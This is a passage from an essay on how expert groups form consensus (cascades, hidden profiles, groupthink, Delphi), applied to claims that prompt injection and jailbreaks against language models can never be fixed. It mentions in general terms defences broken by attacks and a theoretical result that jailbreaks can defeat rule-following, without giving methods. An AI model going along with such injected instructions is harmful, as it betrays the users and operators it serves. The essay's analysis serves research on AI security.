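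| 6 | *b* | *a, a, b* | 2/3 | A |

The third person's own ball points to B, but the two earlier guesses of A outweigh it. The fourth person knows that the third would have said A whichever ball they drew, so the third guess adds no information. The fourth person and everyone after them are therefore in the same position as the third, and all six say A. If they had shown each other the balls, they would have seen four *b*s and two *a*s, which makes urn B four times as likely as urn A.

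A run like this is an information cascade. The first two people both draw the misleading ball one time in nine, and both draw the right one four times in nine. If their draws differ, their guesses cancel out and the next pair starts afresh (assuming that someone with evenly balanced evidence follows their own draw). Cascades therefore settle on the wrong urn one time in five, however long the queue, while a single person is wrong one time in three. But if 11 people wrote down their guesses before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be right about 88 percent of the time, and a bigger group would do better.

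Anderson and Holt's subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 periods in which the early guesses made one possible. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result. They also ran a version that rewarded people for matching the others, modelled on proceedings where people benefit from filing a report that conforms, and saw substantial cascades there too.

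Unlike participants in the urn experiment, who announced only their conclusions, security researchers usually give their reasons too. A fourth speaker at a meeting who says "I spent a year on this design and couldn't break it" gives the others new evidence, while one who says only "I agree with what we've heard" does not. An open letter is closer to the experiment, at least when later signatories can see the earlier names, because a signature doesn't reveal the signatory's private evidence.

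### Evidence that nobody mentions

People often don't share what they know in a group discussion, even though doing so should prevent cascades. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. All three candidates had four bad points each.

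When every member read the full profiles, 83 percent of the 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Each member got a different two, so the four together still had all the information. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A, even though Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that the other members might have information they lacked.

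Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has a 30 percent chance of remembering and mentioning any given fact they have read, a fact that only one person knows comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also argue for whatever they already prefer. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most had read those points at the start. All seven groups that did choose A had at least two members who favoured A from the beginning.

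Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

Sharing all the relevant information in a discussion may not be enough to correct people's judgement. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individual participants misleading partial information about a personnel decision, then had them read a record of a discussion in which every fact came up. The participants still hardly ever found the best answer, because they tended to judge the new facts by the preference they had already formed. Discussion can still improve decisions.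 In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that groups whose members started with this kind of misleading partial information (a "hidden profile") decided better than their members had on average beforehand, though not as well as they could have.

A closed gathering on prompt injection could easily have a hidden profile. Everyone there will know that Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the defences they tested. One guest might also have watched an unpublished design survive a year of attacks, and another might know that a large client's losses have been trivial. Stasser and Titus's evidence suggests that the group would spend most of its time on the 12 broken defences. The unshared facts might equally make the problem look worse, since companies don't publish every breach. The best argument for keeping such a meeting private is that guests can share facts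 they couldn't mention in public, but an outsider can't see whether they did.

### Drifting further the same way

When most members of a group lean the same way, discussion tends to push them further in that direction, an effect called group polarization. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni demonstrated it in 1969 with French secondary-school students, who began with a favourable opinion of Charles de Gaulle and an unfavourable opinion of Americans. Both opinions became more extreme after the students discussed them.

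Discussion can strengthen a group's initial preference without anyone being unreasonable. Stasser and Titus give an example based on a theory by Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur. Three people must choose between option A, which has seven arguments for it, and option B, which has four, and all the arguments are equally convincing. Each person knows all four arguments for B and five for A, four that everyone knows and one that the other two haven't heard. They each start out thinking that A leads by five to four, and if they share everything, they end up thinking that it leads by seven to four. A less flattering explanation is that people like to hold the group's favoured opinion at least as strongly as the other members do, so they shift once they learn where the others stand.

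In Stasser and Titus's study, discussion increased support for the majority's choice whether or not that choice was right. Among students who had read everything, support for the best candidate rose from 67 percent before discussion to 85 percent after it. Among those steered towards candidate B, a weaker candidate, support for B rose from 61 to 75 percent.

If most people at a meeting on AI security already suspect that prompt injection is unsolvable, they will probably leave more convinced of it. Some of that shift may be justified, because they have heard new arguments. But the arguments came from people who mostly shared the suspicion, so the shift also depends partly on who was invited.

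### Closer estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's estimates, without any discussion, affects judgement. They put 144 students at ETH Zurich into groups of 12, seated each student in a separate cubicle, and asked them to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students estimated each quantity five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and no information about the others' answers on the last two. They were paid for accuracy but not for agreement.

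When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's overall error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates than the middle, and the students became more confident. An official who consulted such a group would hear a dozen similar and increasingly confident answers, but would be no better informed than before the members saw each other's estimates.

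The way these quantities fit together is an exact identity:

(group average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − group average)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread (variance) of their estimates. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 test attacks get past a defence, and that two experts guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000, and the spread is 900. After discussing the problem, they revise their guesses to 105 and 115. The group's average and squared error are still 110 and 100, but the members' average squared error has fallen to 125 and the spread to 25. Both experts are now fairly close to the right answer, but it no longer lies between their estimates.

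Becker uses the identity to defend social influence. If the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the members must on average have become more accurate, and another researcher's re-analysis of the Zurich data found that they had. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes a separate set of guessing games in which the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a 100-point scale over three rounds. Becker also calculates that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's accuracy. So Lorenz and colleagues show convincingly that agreement and confidence can grow much faster than accuracy, but they haven't shown that the group gains nothing.

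The students' first guesses also show how much the choice of average matters. The true number of murders was 198. The ordinary average of the guesses was 838, because a few people guessed enormous numbers, while the geometric mean, which dampens extreme values, was 174. Anyone who averages experts' guesses about, say, the cost of a future attack has to make the same choice.

### Groupthink

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, tried to explain bad group decisions with a single theory. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he compared disasters such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs with decisions he thought had gone well, such as the Marshall Plan.

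In Janis's theory, a cohesive group is one whose members value belonging to it. He thought cohesion did harm only in combination with other conditions. Some concern how the group works: it is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no agreed method for weighing evidence, or its members have similar backgrounds. Others concern the situation, such as an outside threat, a recent failure, or little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan. Janis argued that under these conditions members want agreement so much that they stop appraising the options properly.

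Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group can't fail and is morally right. They explain away warnings and underrate their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some appoint themselves to keep unwelcome information from the rest. The group then considers too few options, neglects the risks of the one it prefers and makes no plan for failure.

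People now apply the word "groupthink" to almost any committee that gets something wrong. A US Senate committee used it in 2004 to help explain the mistaken intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. The evidence for the theory is much weaker than its popularity suggests.

Janis worked backwards from famous failures, which makes it easy to find symptoms of groupthink. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, warns of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Successful groups may also have had members who kept quiet, but those groups get less attention. Experiments have, at best, supported parts of the theory. Matie Flowers found in 1977 that groups with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, much as Janis would expect. She also found that cohesion, which the theory treats as the main factor, made no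 difference.

Two reviews of groupthink research were published in 1998, the theory's 25th anniversary. James Esser, who was sympathetic to the theory, found that experiments had tested only a few of its conditions at a time, and that the evidence was inconsistent for cohesion but stronger for directive leadership. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis found little evidence for the complete model, in which all the conditions combine to produce all the symptoms. They preferred a narrower version in which a threatened group tries to protect its good opinion of itself. The same year, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using records that were secret when Janis wrote, and concluded that President Kennedy's political calculations explained more of it than Janis had thought.

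A closed gathering of security researchers meets several of Janis's conditions for groupthink. The field is small, the members have similar training, they meet in private, and they face an outside threat. That isn't enough to diagnose groupthink, and knowing each other may even help them. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups a murder mystery. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the culprit. When each member had clues that the others lacked, groups with members who knew each other did better, because they pooled their clues while the strangers only combined their opinions.

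### When talking helps

Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose the E, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could.

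In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave university students a puzzle of this kind. Only 9 percent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. A simple vote among the members would usually have produced the wrong answer. Groups succeed because once someone explains the 7, the others can see that the explanation is right, even if the person giving it isn't popular or senior.

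Discussion can also help with estimates. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, and many then formed groups of five, talked briefly and agreed on an answer. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The groups couldn't hear each other, so each could benefit from discussion without spreading its mistakes to the others.

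The effect of discussion also depends on who communicates with whom. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to networks or to a control group that revised its estimates without seeing anyone else's. The average estimate became more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts. In centralised networks, where a few people had far more influence than the rest, the average was as likely to get worse as to get better.

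The explanation lies in how people revise. In the researchers' model, each person's new estimate is

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates they can see

where α is the weight they give to their own opinion. Suppose that the truth is again 100, and that three experts who can all see each other say 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. If the accurate one is stubborn (α = 0.9) and the others are flexible (α = 0.5), the new estimates are 104.5, 130 and 137.5, and the average improves to 124. If the stubborn one is instead the expert who said 160, the average worsens to 136. Decentralised networks helped because people who were nearer the truth tended to revise less.

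*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that a group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. It defines a tricky question as one that people are likely to answer confidently but wrongly, which isn't the same as a hard question. Nobody can yet tell whether the researchers who are surest that prompt injection is permanent are also the most accurate.

Differences in ability can also make group decisions worse. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports that in perceptual tasks, pairs with similar ability gained from deciding together, while unequal pairs lost. This complicates the advice to invite a processor designer to a panel on language models, because the designer's different background helps only if the other panelists can tell which of the designer's opinions deserve weight.

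### What a group can demonstrate

A researcher who thinks a particular defence is broken can break it in front of the group. If someone objects that a small change would have stopped the attack, the researcher can make the change and try again. Testing a defence this way is as close as security research comes to the card puzzle, because one successful attack refutes the claim that the defence works, and a junior member of the group can produce it as well as a famous one. A group's agreement that current defences fail therefore deserves a lot of trust.

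The claim that no defence will ever work is also a general rule that a single working defence would refute. But nobody at the meeting can produce a defence that somebody might invent in 2031, so the group sees the same thing whether a working defence is impossible or just hasn't been invented yet. Discussion therefore has no way of correcting a wrong majority comparable to the one that made Moshman and Geil's groups so successful.

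The other readings of "unfixable" fall in between. On the architecture reading, a group can inspect how a model handles its tokens and agree that it has no firm boundary between instructions and data, but it is harder to settle whether developers could train one into it. A proof could make even the perfect-defence reading demonstrable if the experts agreed that the proof's assumptions matched real systems. A dated claim is a forecast, so the studies of estimation apply, although the answer doesn't exist yet. The acceptable-risk reading depends partly on values, so the evidence on political opinions is a closer match. Franzen and Mader found that 38 percent of answers conformed when their accomplices gave opinions about Swiss politics instead of judging line lengths.

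What a group believes about its task also affects its judgement. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery and then met to discuss it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they didn't. When the critical clues weren't given to every member, the groups that believed they had enough evidence spent more of their discussion on those clues, and 67 percent of them found the culprit, compared with 35 percent of the others. A panel that asks whether prompt injection is solvable probably thinks it is giving an opinion. It might do better to ask whether a particular attack would still work on an agent that couldn't send email, because its members would then know there was an answer to find.

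A group may wrongly carry its confidence in one claim over to the other. Someone who has just broken a defence in front of twenty colleagues has earned authority on whether that defence works, but the colleagues are likely to give more weight to that person's view of the next twenty years as well.

### Students and specialists

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who usually had little stake in the answer and spent minutes on a problem the experimenter had already solved. Experts on prompt injection have worked on it for years, know many of the other participants and have published opinions to defend. Their knowledge should protect them somewhat. Lorenz and colleagues found milder effects on easier questions and among people more confident in their answers. But panels usually meet to discuss questions that even specialists find hard.

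Experiments with professionals suggest that expertise gives some protection against the errors that groups can cause, but not complete protection. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List ran a version of the urn game with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and found them better than students at judging how informative an earlier announcement was. James Larson and colleagues (1996) studied hospital teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student, who watched different videos of a patient before discussing the case. Information that all three had seen was more likely to come up, and came up earlier, than information only one of them had, as with the imaginary student president. Professionals can also benefit from group influence. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* mentions research in which decentralised networks reduced race and gender biases in clinical settings.

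So we can reasonably expect the same tendencies among security experts, but not the same numbers. The gap of 83 to 18 percent came from an experiment designed to hide the right answer, which may be much less hidden in a real meeting. Becker also notes that the effect of social influence on yes-or-no beliefs remains largely unexplored, and changing the participants would not fix that. This matters here because experts are usually asked a yes-or-no question about whether a problem is unfixable.

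## How a private agreement becomes a public statement

In November 2025, 40 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, for a week-long, invitation-only seminar on the security and privacy of LLMs. One participant was Tim Van hamme, a co-founder of Blue41, which sells monitoring software for AI agents. Blue41's *Inside the AI Security Conclave*, a blog post published the following week, describes a clear consensus among the researchers that LLMs "will always be vulnerable to determined adversaries".

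*Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, the official seminar report by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, records no such consensus. It lists the participants, summarises ten talks and prints reports from six working groups, each under its members' names. The claims most like Blue41's come from individual talks. Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania presented a theoretical result that a certain kind of jailbreak can always defeat a model's rule-following, because of how LLMs relate tokens to one another, but he planned to end with "some optimistic discussion". Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, called his talk "Is AI Security Doomed?" and finished with promising directions for defence.

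Blue41 may still have described the mood correctly. People often don't write down what everyone in the room takes for granted, and most participants would probably have agreed that no current LLM can withstand every attacker. But the official report mentions no vote, and in the same post Blue41 says that guardrails will keep failing and invites readers to book an introduction to its product. The post also lists Oxford, ETH Zurich and Bosch among the institutions represented, but the official report includes none of them in the participants' affiliations, though this may be because some people changed jobs or have more than one affiliation.

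Anyone who read only the blog post would think 40 experts had reached a verdict. Most closed gatherings don't produce a second public account that readers could use to check the first.

### What four meetings published

Three other recent meetings on AI security and safety produced public documents. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) describes a 2025 workshop on AI agents run by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the think tank RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) summarises an open meeting that the US National Academies held in April 2026 at the request of the National Science Foundation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a longer document, came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026 and has three lead writers and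 more than 100 named contributors.

| Meeting | Who took part | How the text came about | Wording about what can't be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, RAND and Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | 12 named contributors and an unstated number of anonymous ones | Three authors wrote up the group discussions | Security breaches of agents are "inevitable" |
| Dagstuhl, November 2025 | 40 named participants | Six groups presented their work to the others and signed separate reports | Robust detection of LLM-written peer reviews is "not currently feasible" |
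| National Academies, April 2026 | Named speakers, with an audience in the room and online | A short official summary, with an issue paper to follow | None |
| Singapore, May 2026 | More than 100 named contributors from 13 countries | Participants commented on a draft over several rounds | Human disagreement about how AI should behave is "fundamentally unsolvable" |

Neither the workshop report nor the Dagstuhl report calls prompt injection or jailbreaking unsolvable, and the Academies' summary gives no verdicts. Casper and Mindermann write in their section on adversarial robustness that attackers can consistently get past the safeguards on leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. They list defences against prompt injection as a research priority.

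Nichols and colleagues come closest to the NCSC's subject when they discuss separating an agent's data from its instructions, the boundary that David C says LLMs lack. The workshop report lists this separation as an open problem and a research need, which is a strange description of something the participants had agreed was impossible.

### The question

The organisers of a meeting choose what it will discuss, and the published text seldom shows how much that choice shaped the conclusions. Nichols and colleagues are an exception, because their appendix lists the questions they gave each group. One set begins by stating that malicious agents "will be a fact of life" and asks how to protect other people from them. They write in the body of the report that the world will inevitably be filled with both helpful and malicious agents. They are probably right, but the organisers had assumed this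 from the start, and a reader without the appendix would think the workshop had concluded it.

The organisers also asked every group, in each session, which technical limitations were preventing progress. People who spend a day answering that question will list many. Their answers are useful for planning research, but they are poor evidence of whether the limitations are permanent.

The National Academies' meeting is to produce an issue paper. *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, the project page, says the paper will "highlight where traditional cybersecurity models fall short". The formal task further down the page is more even-handed and covers both the applicability and the limitations of those models. In August 2026, the page still listed the paper as in progress.

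Organisers can also choose questions that experts have already settled. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held more than a hundred consensus conferences on medical questions between 1977 and 2013. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), the philosopher Miriam Solomon found that they usually took place after the specialists had come to agree. The NIH wanted topics with enough evidence for a panel to reach a conclusion, so it tended to avoid questions that specialists still disputed. The conferences were useful for telling doctors what specialists thought, but the panel's agreement added little to the specialists' existing agreement.

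### The draft

An NIH panel listened to speakers for about a day and a half, wrote its statement overnight, presented it to the audience the next morning, revised it and then met the press. Its members were not supposed to have taken a public position on the question, a condition that a panel on prompt injection could not be expected to meet. But a tired group with a press conference in a few hours has good reason to accept wording that none of its members likes much.

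There was more time to write the Singapore document. It started from the previous year's version, went in draft to the steering committee and every participant, and was revised several times after written and spoken comments. The aim was to bring together "points of broad consensus", but Casper and Mindermann don't say how broad the support for a point had to be, or which points didn't get enough. Under a process like this, a sentence can survive because a hundred people agree with it, or because most of them were concentrating on other sections and didn't object.

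A statement can leave out most of what its signers think, even when they all sincerely agree with it. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of an adequate defence against prompt injection by 2030, and five say 5 percent and five say 45 percent. All ten can honestly sign a statement that such a defence is unlikely, and so can ten experts who all say 5 percent. The public reads the same sentence in both cases, even though the average estimate is 25 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second, and half of the first group thinks such a defence is almost as likely as not.

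In the 1950s the National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists how much radiation the public could tolerate. The panel recommended an average limit of 10 roentgens (a unit of exposure) to the reproductive organs by the age of 30. According to the philosopher John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), its members disagreed sharply about how much genetic damage radiation would do, but worried that the public would stop listening to geneticists who quarrelled openly. So they agreed to let a common position stand as the panel's view, which did not require each of them to believe it.

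The geneticists had a respectable argument for not fighting in public over the size of the damage. They all thought that exposure should be lower, and a public fight might have led officials to do nothing. Security researchers who want companies to stop giving agents access to everything are in a similar position. They can all support "prompt injection may never be fixed" as a warning while disagreeing widely about how likely it is to be true.

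Sometimes a group leaves a subject out because it can't find wording that its members will accept. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported wide agreement that a large loss of this ice was very unlikely before 2100. Over the next few years, scientists saw glaciers speed up in ways their models couldn't reproduce. *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), by Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, describes how the scientists writing the IPCC's 2007 report no longer trusted the old models but couldn't agree on what should replace them.

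The IPCC published a projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s that excluded any future rapid change in the flow of ice. Its 2001 range had been 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who looked only at the numbers would have thought the worst case had improved, when the scientists had become less sure how bad it could be. The IPCC stated the exclusion in the table's heading and explained in the text that it couldn't give an upper bound, but many readers remember only the numbers.

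Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that governments by then needed a full account of the uncertainty more than another agreed estimate. A panel on prompt injection could make the IPCC's mistake in the opposite direction. If its members agree about today's models but not about future designs, the easiest statement to draft is one about today's models, and readers may assume it covers future designs too.

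### The dissenters

The US intelligence agencies took about three weeks to produce their secret October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The secret estimate included dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau didn't think the evidence amounted to a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most of the agencies thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else.

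A few days later the CIA published a version for the public. The secret text said "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version said only "Iraq has continued". The public version mentioned the disagreement about the tubes but attributed the minority view to "some" specialists, so readers couldn't know that these included the people who understood centrifuges best. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing these caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

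The same committee blamed groupthink for the estimate itself. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had earlier investigated an intelligence failure for the CIA, objected in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He pointed out that Janis's theory is about small, close-knit groups that meet face to face, whereas thousands of people in rival agencies had worked on Iraq. Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, had also believed that Iraq had such weapons. Jervis thought the analysts shared a plausible assumption that Saddam Hussein wouldn't have obstructed inspectors for years without something to hide. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but might not have changed their conclusion.

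If Jervis is right, looking for signs of social pressure won't reveal the most dangerous kind of agreement. When everyone at a meeting has independently concluded that what has failed so far will keep failing, they can agree without any pressure.

A public statement can include a minority's view if the organisers allow it. In 1997 an NIH panel declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties, and its statement included a minority report. At Dagstuhl, the eight members of the group on peer review agreed that nobody can yet reliably detect reviews written by an LLM. They also recorded that their opinions "varied considerably" on whether using LLMs in science was a problem, and set out the competing arguments. That makes their agreement about detection easier to believe, because they evidently didn't feel obliged to agree about everything.

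### The Chatham House Rule

Many closed gatherings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use anything they hear but may not reveal anyone's name or affiliation.

Without names, outsiders can't judge the speakers or tell when two meetings drew on the same people. Published names let readers see this overlap and allow for it. Hyrum Anderson and Jonathan Petit were both at Dagstuhl and are both in the programme of the April meeting, the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026). Dawn Song contributed to the workshop report and sat on the Singapore steering committee, and the Singapore contributors include Matthew Jagielski, who ran the ICLR poll. Outsiders can't check whether the workshop's anonymous contributors also took part elsewhere. The same is true of the "more than 20 experts" behind a paper on security priorities, because Irregular's *Introducing AI Security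 Priorities* announces the paper without naming the experts.

But the Rule allows more than people tend to assume. Anyone can still publish how many people attended, how many agreed, how sure they were and what the best objection was. Summaries often leave these out anyway. For instance, *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, from the think tank IST, reports that "some participants stressed" a point about agent security at IST's workshop, which could mean two people or most of the room. An organiser could write "14 of 20 agreed, and the other six expected a new architecture to solve the problem" without revealing anyone's identity.

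The main argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely. An engineer at an AI company can tell a closed meeting that the company's defence failed last month, which the press office would not allow in public. Some evidence for this comes from central banking. In 1993 the members of the committee that sets US interest rates (the FOMC) learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, a later study of the same change by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), also found more conformity, but it found that members came better prepared and concluded that the overall effect was positive.

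Security meetings have a second reason for confidentiality that central bank meetings mostly lack, because a detailed account of an attack that still works also tells readers how to carry it out. Researchers usually deal with this by telling the developer first and publishing once there is a fix, but that works less well if the point of the meeting is that there may never be one.

Both arguments justify keeping names and techniques private, but not publishing a consensus without saying how the organisers established it. If the participants spoke more frankly because the meeting was closed, they presumably also disagreed more frankly, and an honest summary would report that disagreement.

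### The headline

Journalists then have to fit the result into a headline. David C had written in a post for the NCSC that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated and that there was "a good chance" it wouldn't be. The news site CyberScoop reported in its headline that the UK's cyber agency warned LLMs "will always be vulnerable", the same phrase Blue41 had used about Dagstuhl a few weeks earlier. Other outlets were more careful. The Record wrote that the attacks "might never go away", and the security company Malwarebytes wrote that the problem "may never be fixed".

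Two of these three headlines kept the hedge, which is better than critics of the press might expect. All three left out the author and presented one technical director's signed argument as a warning from the NCSC or, in The Record's version, from "UK intelligence" (the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ).

A fuller news report can distinguish one expert's view from the group's. Sharon Goldman (2026) covered a meeting of standards bodies and security specialists near Washington in the *Fortune* article *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*. Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev concluded that defenders must keep updating their systems to make new attacks difficult and expensive to find. Goldman attributed the claim to Vassilev alone, though a less careful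 reporter could have written "experts say AI can't be secured" from the same notes. Goldman also reported that many attendees were optimistic that the industry would catch up.

Organisations also promote their own reports. A co-author of the workshop report wrote in Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents* that the report drew on "leading minds in agentic AI". Readers have to open the report to learn that its conclusions might not reflect the views of everyone consulted and that it had no formal peer review.

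### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Philosophers have tried to say when an outsider can infer from a consensus that the experts know something. Boaz Miller's *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) argues that knowledge must explain the agreement better than alternatives such as luck, shared error and common interests. Miller proposes three signs that it does: the experts come from varied social backgrounds, several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. He calls the last sign "social calibration", which is unrelated to how well anyone's probabilities match events.

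Statements about prompt injection do quite well on the second sign if they are about current models, because the evidence comes from both the design of LLMs and attacks on them. They do worse on the third, because experts use "unfixable" in several senses. That problem is the easiest of the three to fix, since the organisers only have to define the word before they ask the experts.

In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (2016), Jacob Stegenga argues that a conference convened to weigh evidence should consider all that is available, assess it by more than one standard of quality, and narrow the differences between its members' assessments. He thinks conferences can do the first two fairly easily but that the third is harder. To an outsider reading the published statement, the differences seem to have vanished because there is only one text, and the statement often doesn't show what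 range of evidence the members considered. To check whether their differences narrowed, the outsider would need the members' opinions from both before and after the meeting.

Solomon sets a stricter standard in *Social Empiricism* (2001). She argues that disagreement is normal and healthy in science, and that consensus is appropriate only when one theory accounts for all the empirical successes in its field. If a rival theory has a success, some scientists ought to keep working on it. The view that prompt injection is permanent explains very well why so many filters and training methods have failed. But if restricting what an agent can do makes some attacks harmless, the view that good design can solve the problem has a success too. By Solomon's standard, the field should then keep the question open, even if most of its members think the problem is probably permanent.

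A closed gathering makes each of these tests harder to apply. Miller's requires knowing who took part, Stegenga's what evidence they considered, and Solomon's what successes the losing side had, which the participants have the least reason to mention in a joint statement.

### When the evidence has to stay secret

Suppose two AI companies announce that their unreleased models have found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say they have told their government and that the public is in no immediate danger, but they won't name the algorithms or publish their methods.

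The secrecy would be easy to defend, because a published method might help criminals or hostile governments read other people's messages. It would also leave the public unable to check a claim by two companies that benefit when people believe their models are extraordinarily capable.

Other evidence could fill part of the gap. Another country's security agency might confirm that the discovery was new and valid. The companies might also hurry to replace the cryptography in their own systems, which is slow and expensive work that few would do just for publicity.

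Both would be strong evidence that the weaknesses were real, but weaker evidence of how serious they were. If the foreign agency had learned of the discovery from the first government, which had learned of it from the companies, the agency's view of the danger might be based partly on the companies' view.

People can prove that they have a secret method without revealing it. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia, who was keeping secret his method for solving a kind of cubic equation, won a public contest by solving all 30 of his opponent's problems. A company that could break a cipher could do something similar by decrypting messages that strangers had encrypted for the purpose. If the weakness is real but too slow to exploit in practice, the company could show the full argument to a few outside cryptographers and let them publish their verdict under their own names. It could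 also publish a digital fingerprint of the paper now and the paper itself later, which would prove that nobody had changed the paper in between, provided the company hadn't also broken the fingerprinting method.

All of this works because the companies claim to have found something. A competent outsider who sees an attack can check it, and the public can then rely on that person without seeing the attack. If a closed gathering announced that prompt injection is unfixable and that its evidence is too dangerous to release, an outside reviewer could confirm that the attacks work, that the defences in question failed, and that the participants agreed. The reviewer could also check a mathematical proof, if the evidence included one. But if the group had inferred from a long run of successful attacks that no defence will ever work, the reviewer could only offer another expert opinion on whether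 the inference seemed reasonable.

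## Structured methods for collecting expert judgement

Many of the failures described in the last two sections happened because the groups had no rules for how to talk, draft and sign. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges. Engineers and governments have used it for decades to estimate quantities that nobody could measure. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 safety assessment of five American nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities.

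Delphi and the IDEA protocol, two of the best-known procedures, control how experts exchange opinions. A third, Roger Cooke's classical model, tests how good the experts are.

### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A typical study goes like this:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions and background material. Each expert answers alone and in writing, with reasons. Nobody hears an earlier answer, so an information cascade can't start.
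2. The facilitator removes the names. This weakens conformity and deference to rank, because a student's objection looks the same on the page as a professor's.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and of the arguments for the high and low ones. A fact that only one person knew now reaches the whole panel, which often doesn't happen in an ordinary discussion.
4. Each expert revises their answer in private, or leaves it alone. Since nobody knows who said what, changing one's mind costs no embarrassment. The panel repeats the last two steps until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out.

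A three-round study usually takes three or four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

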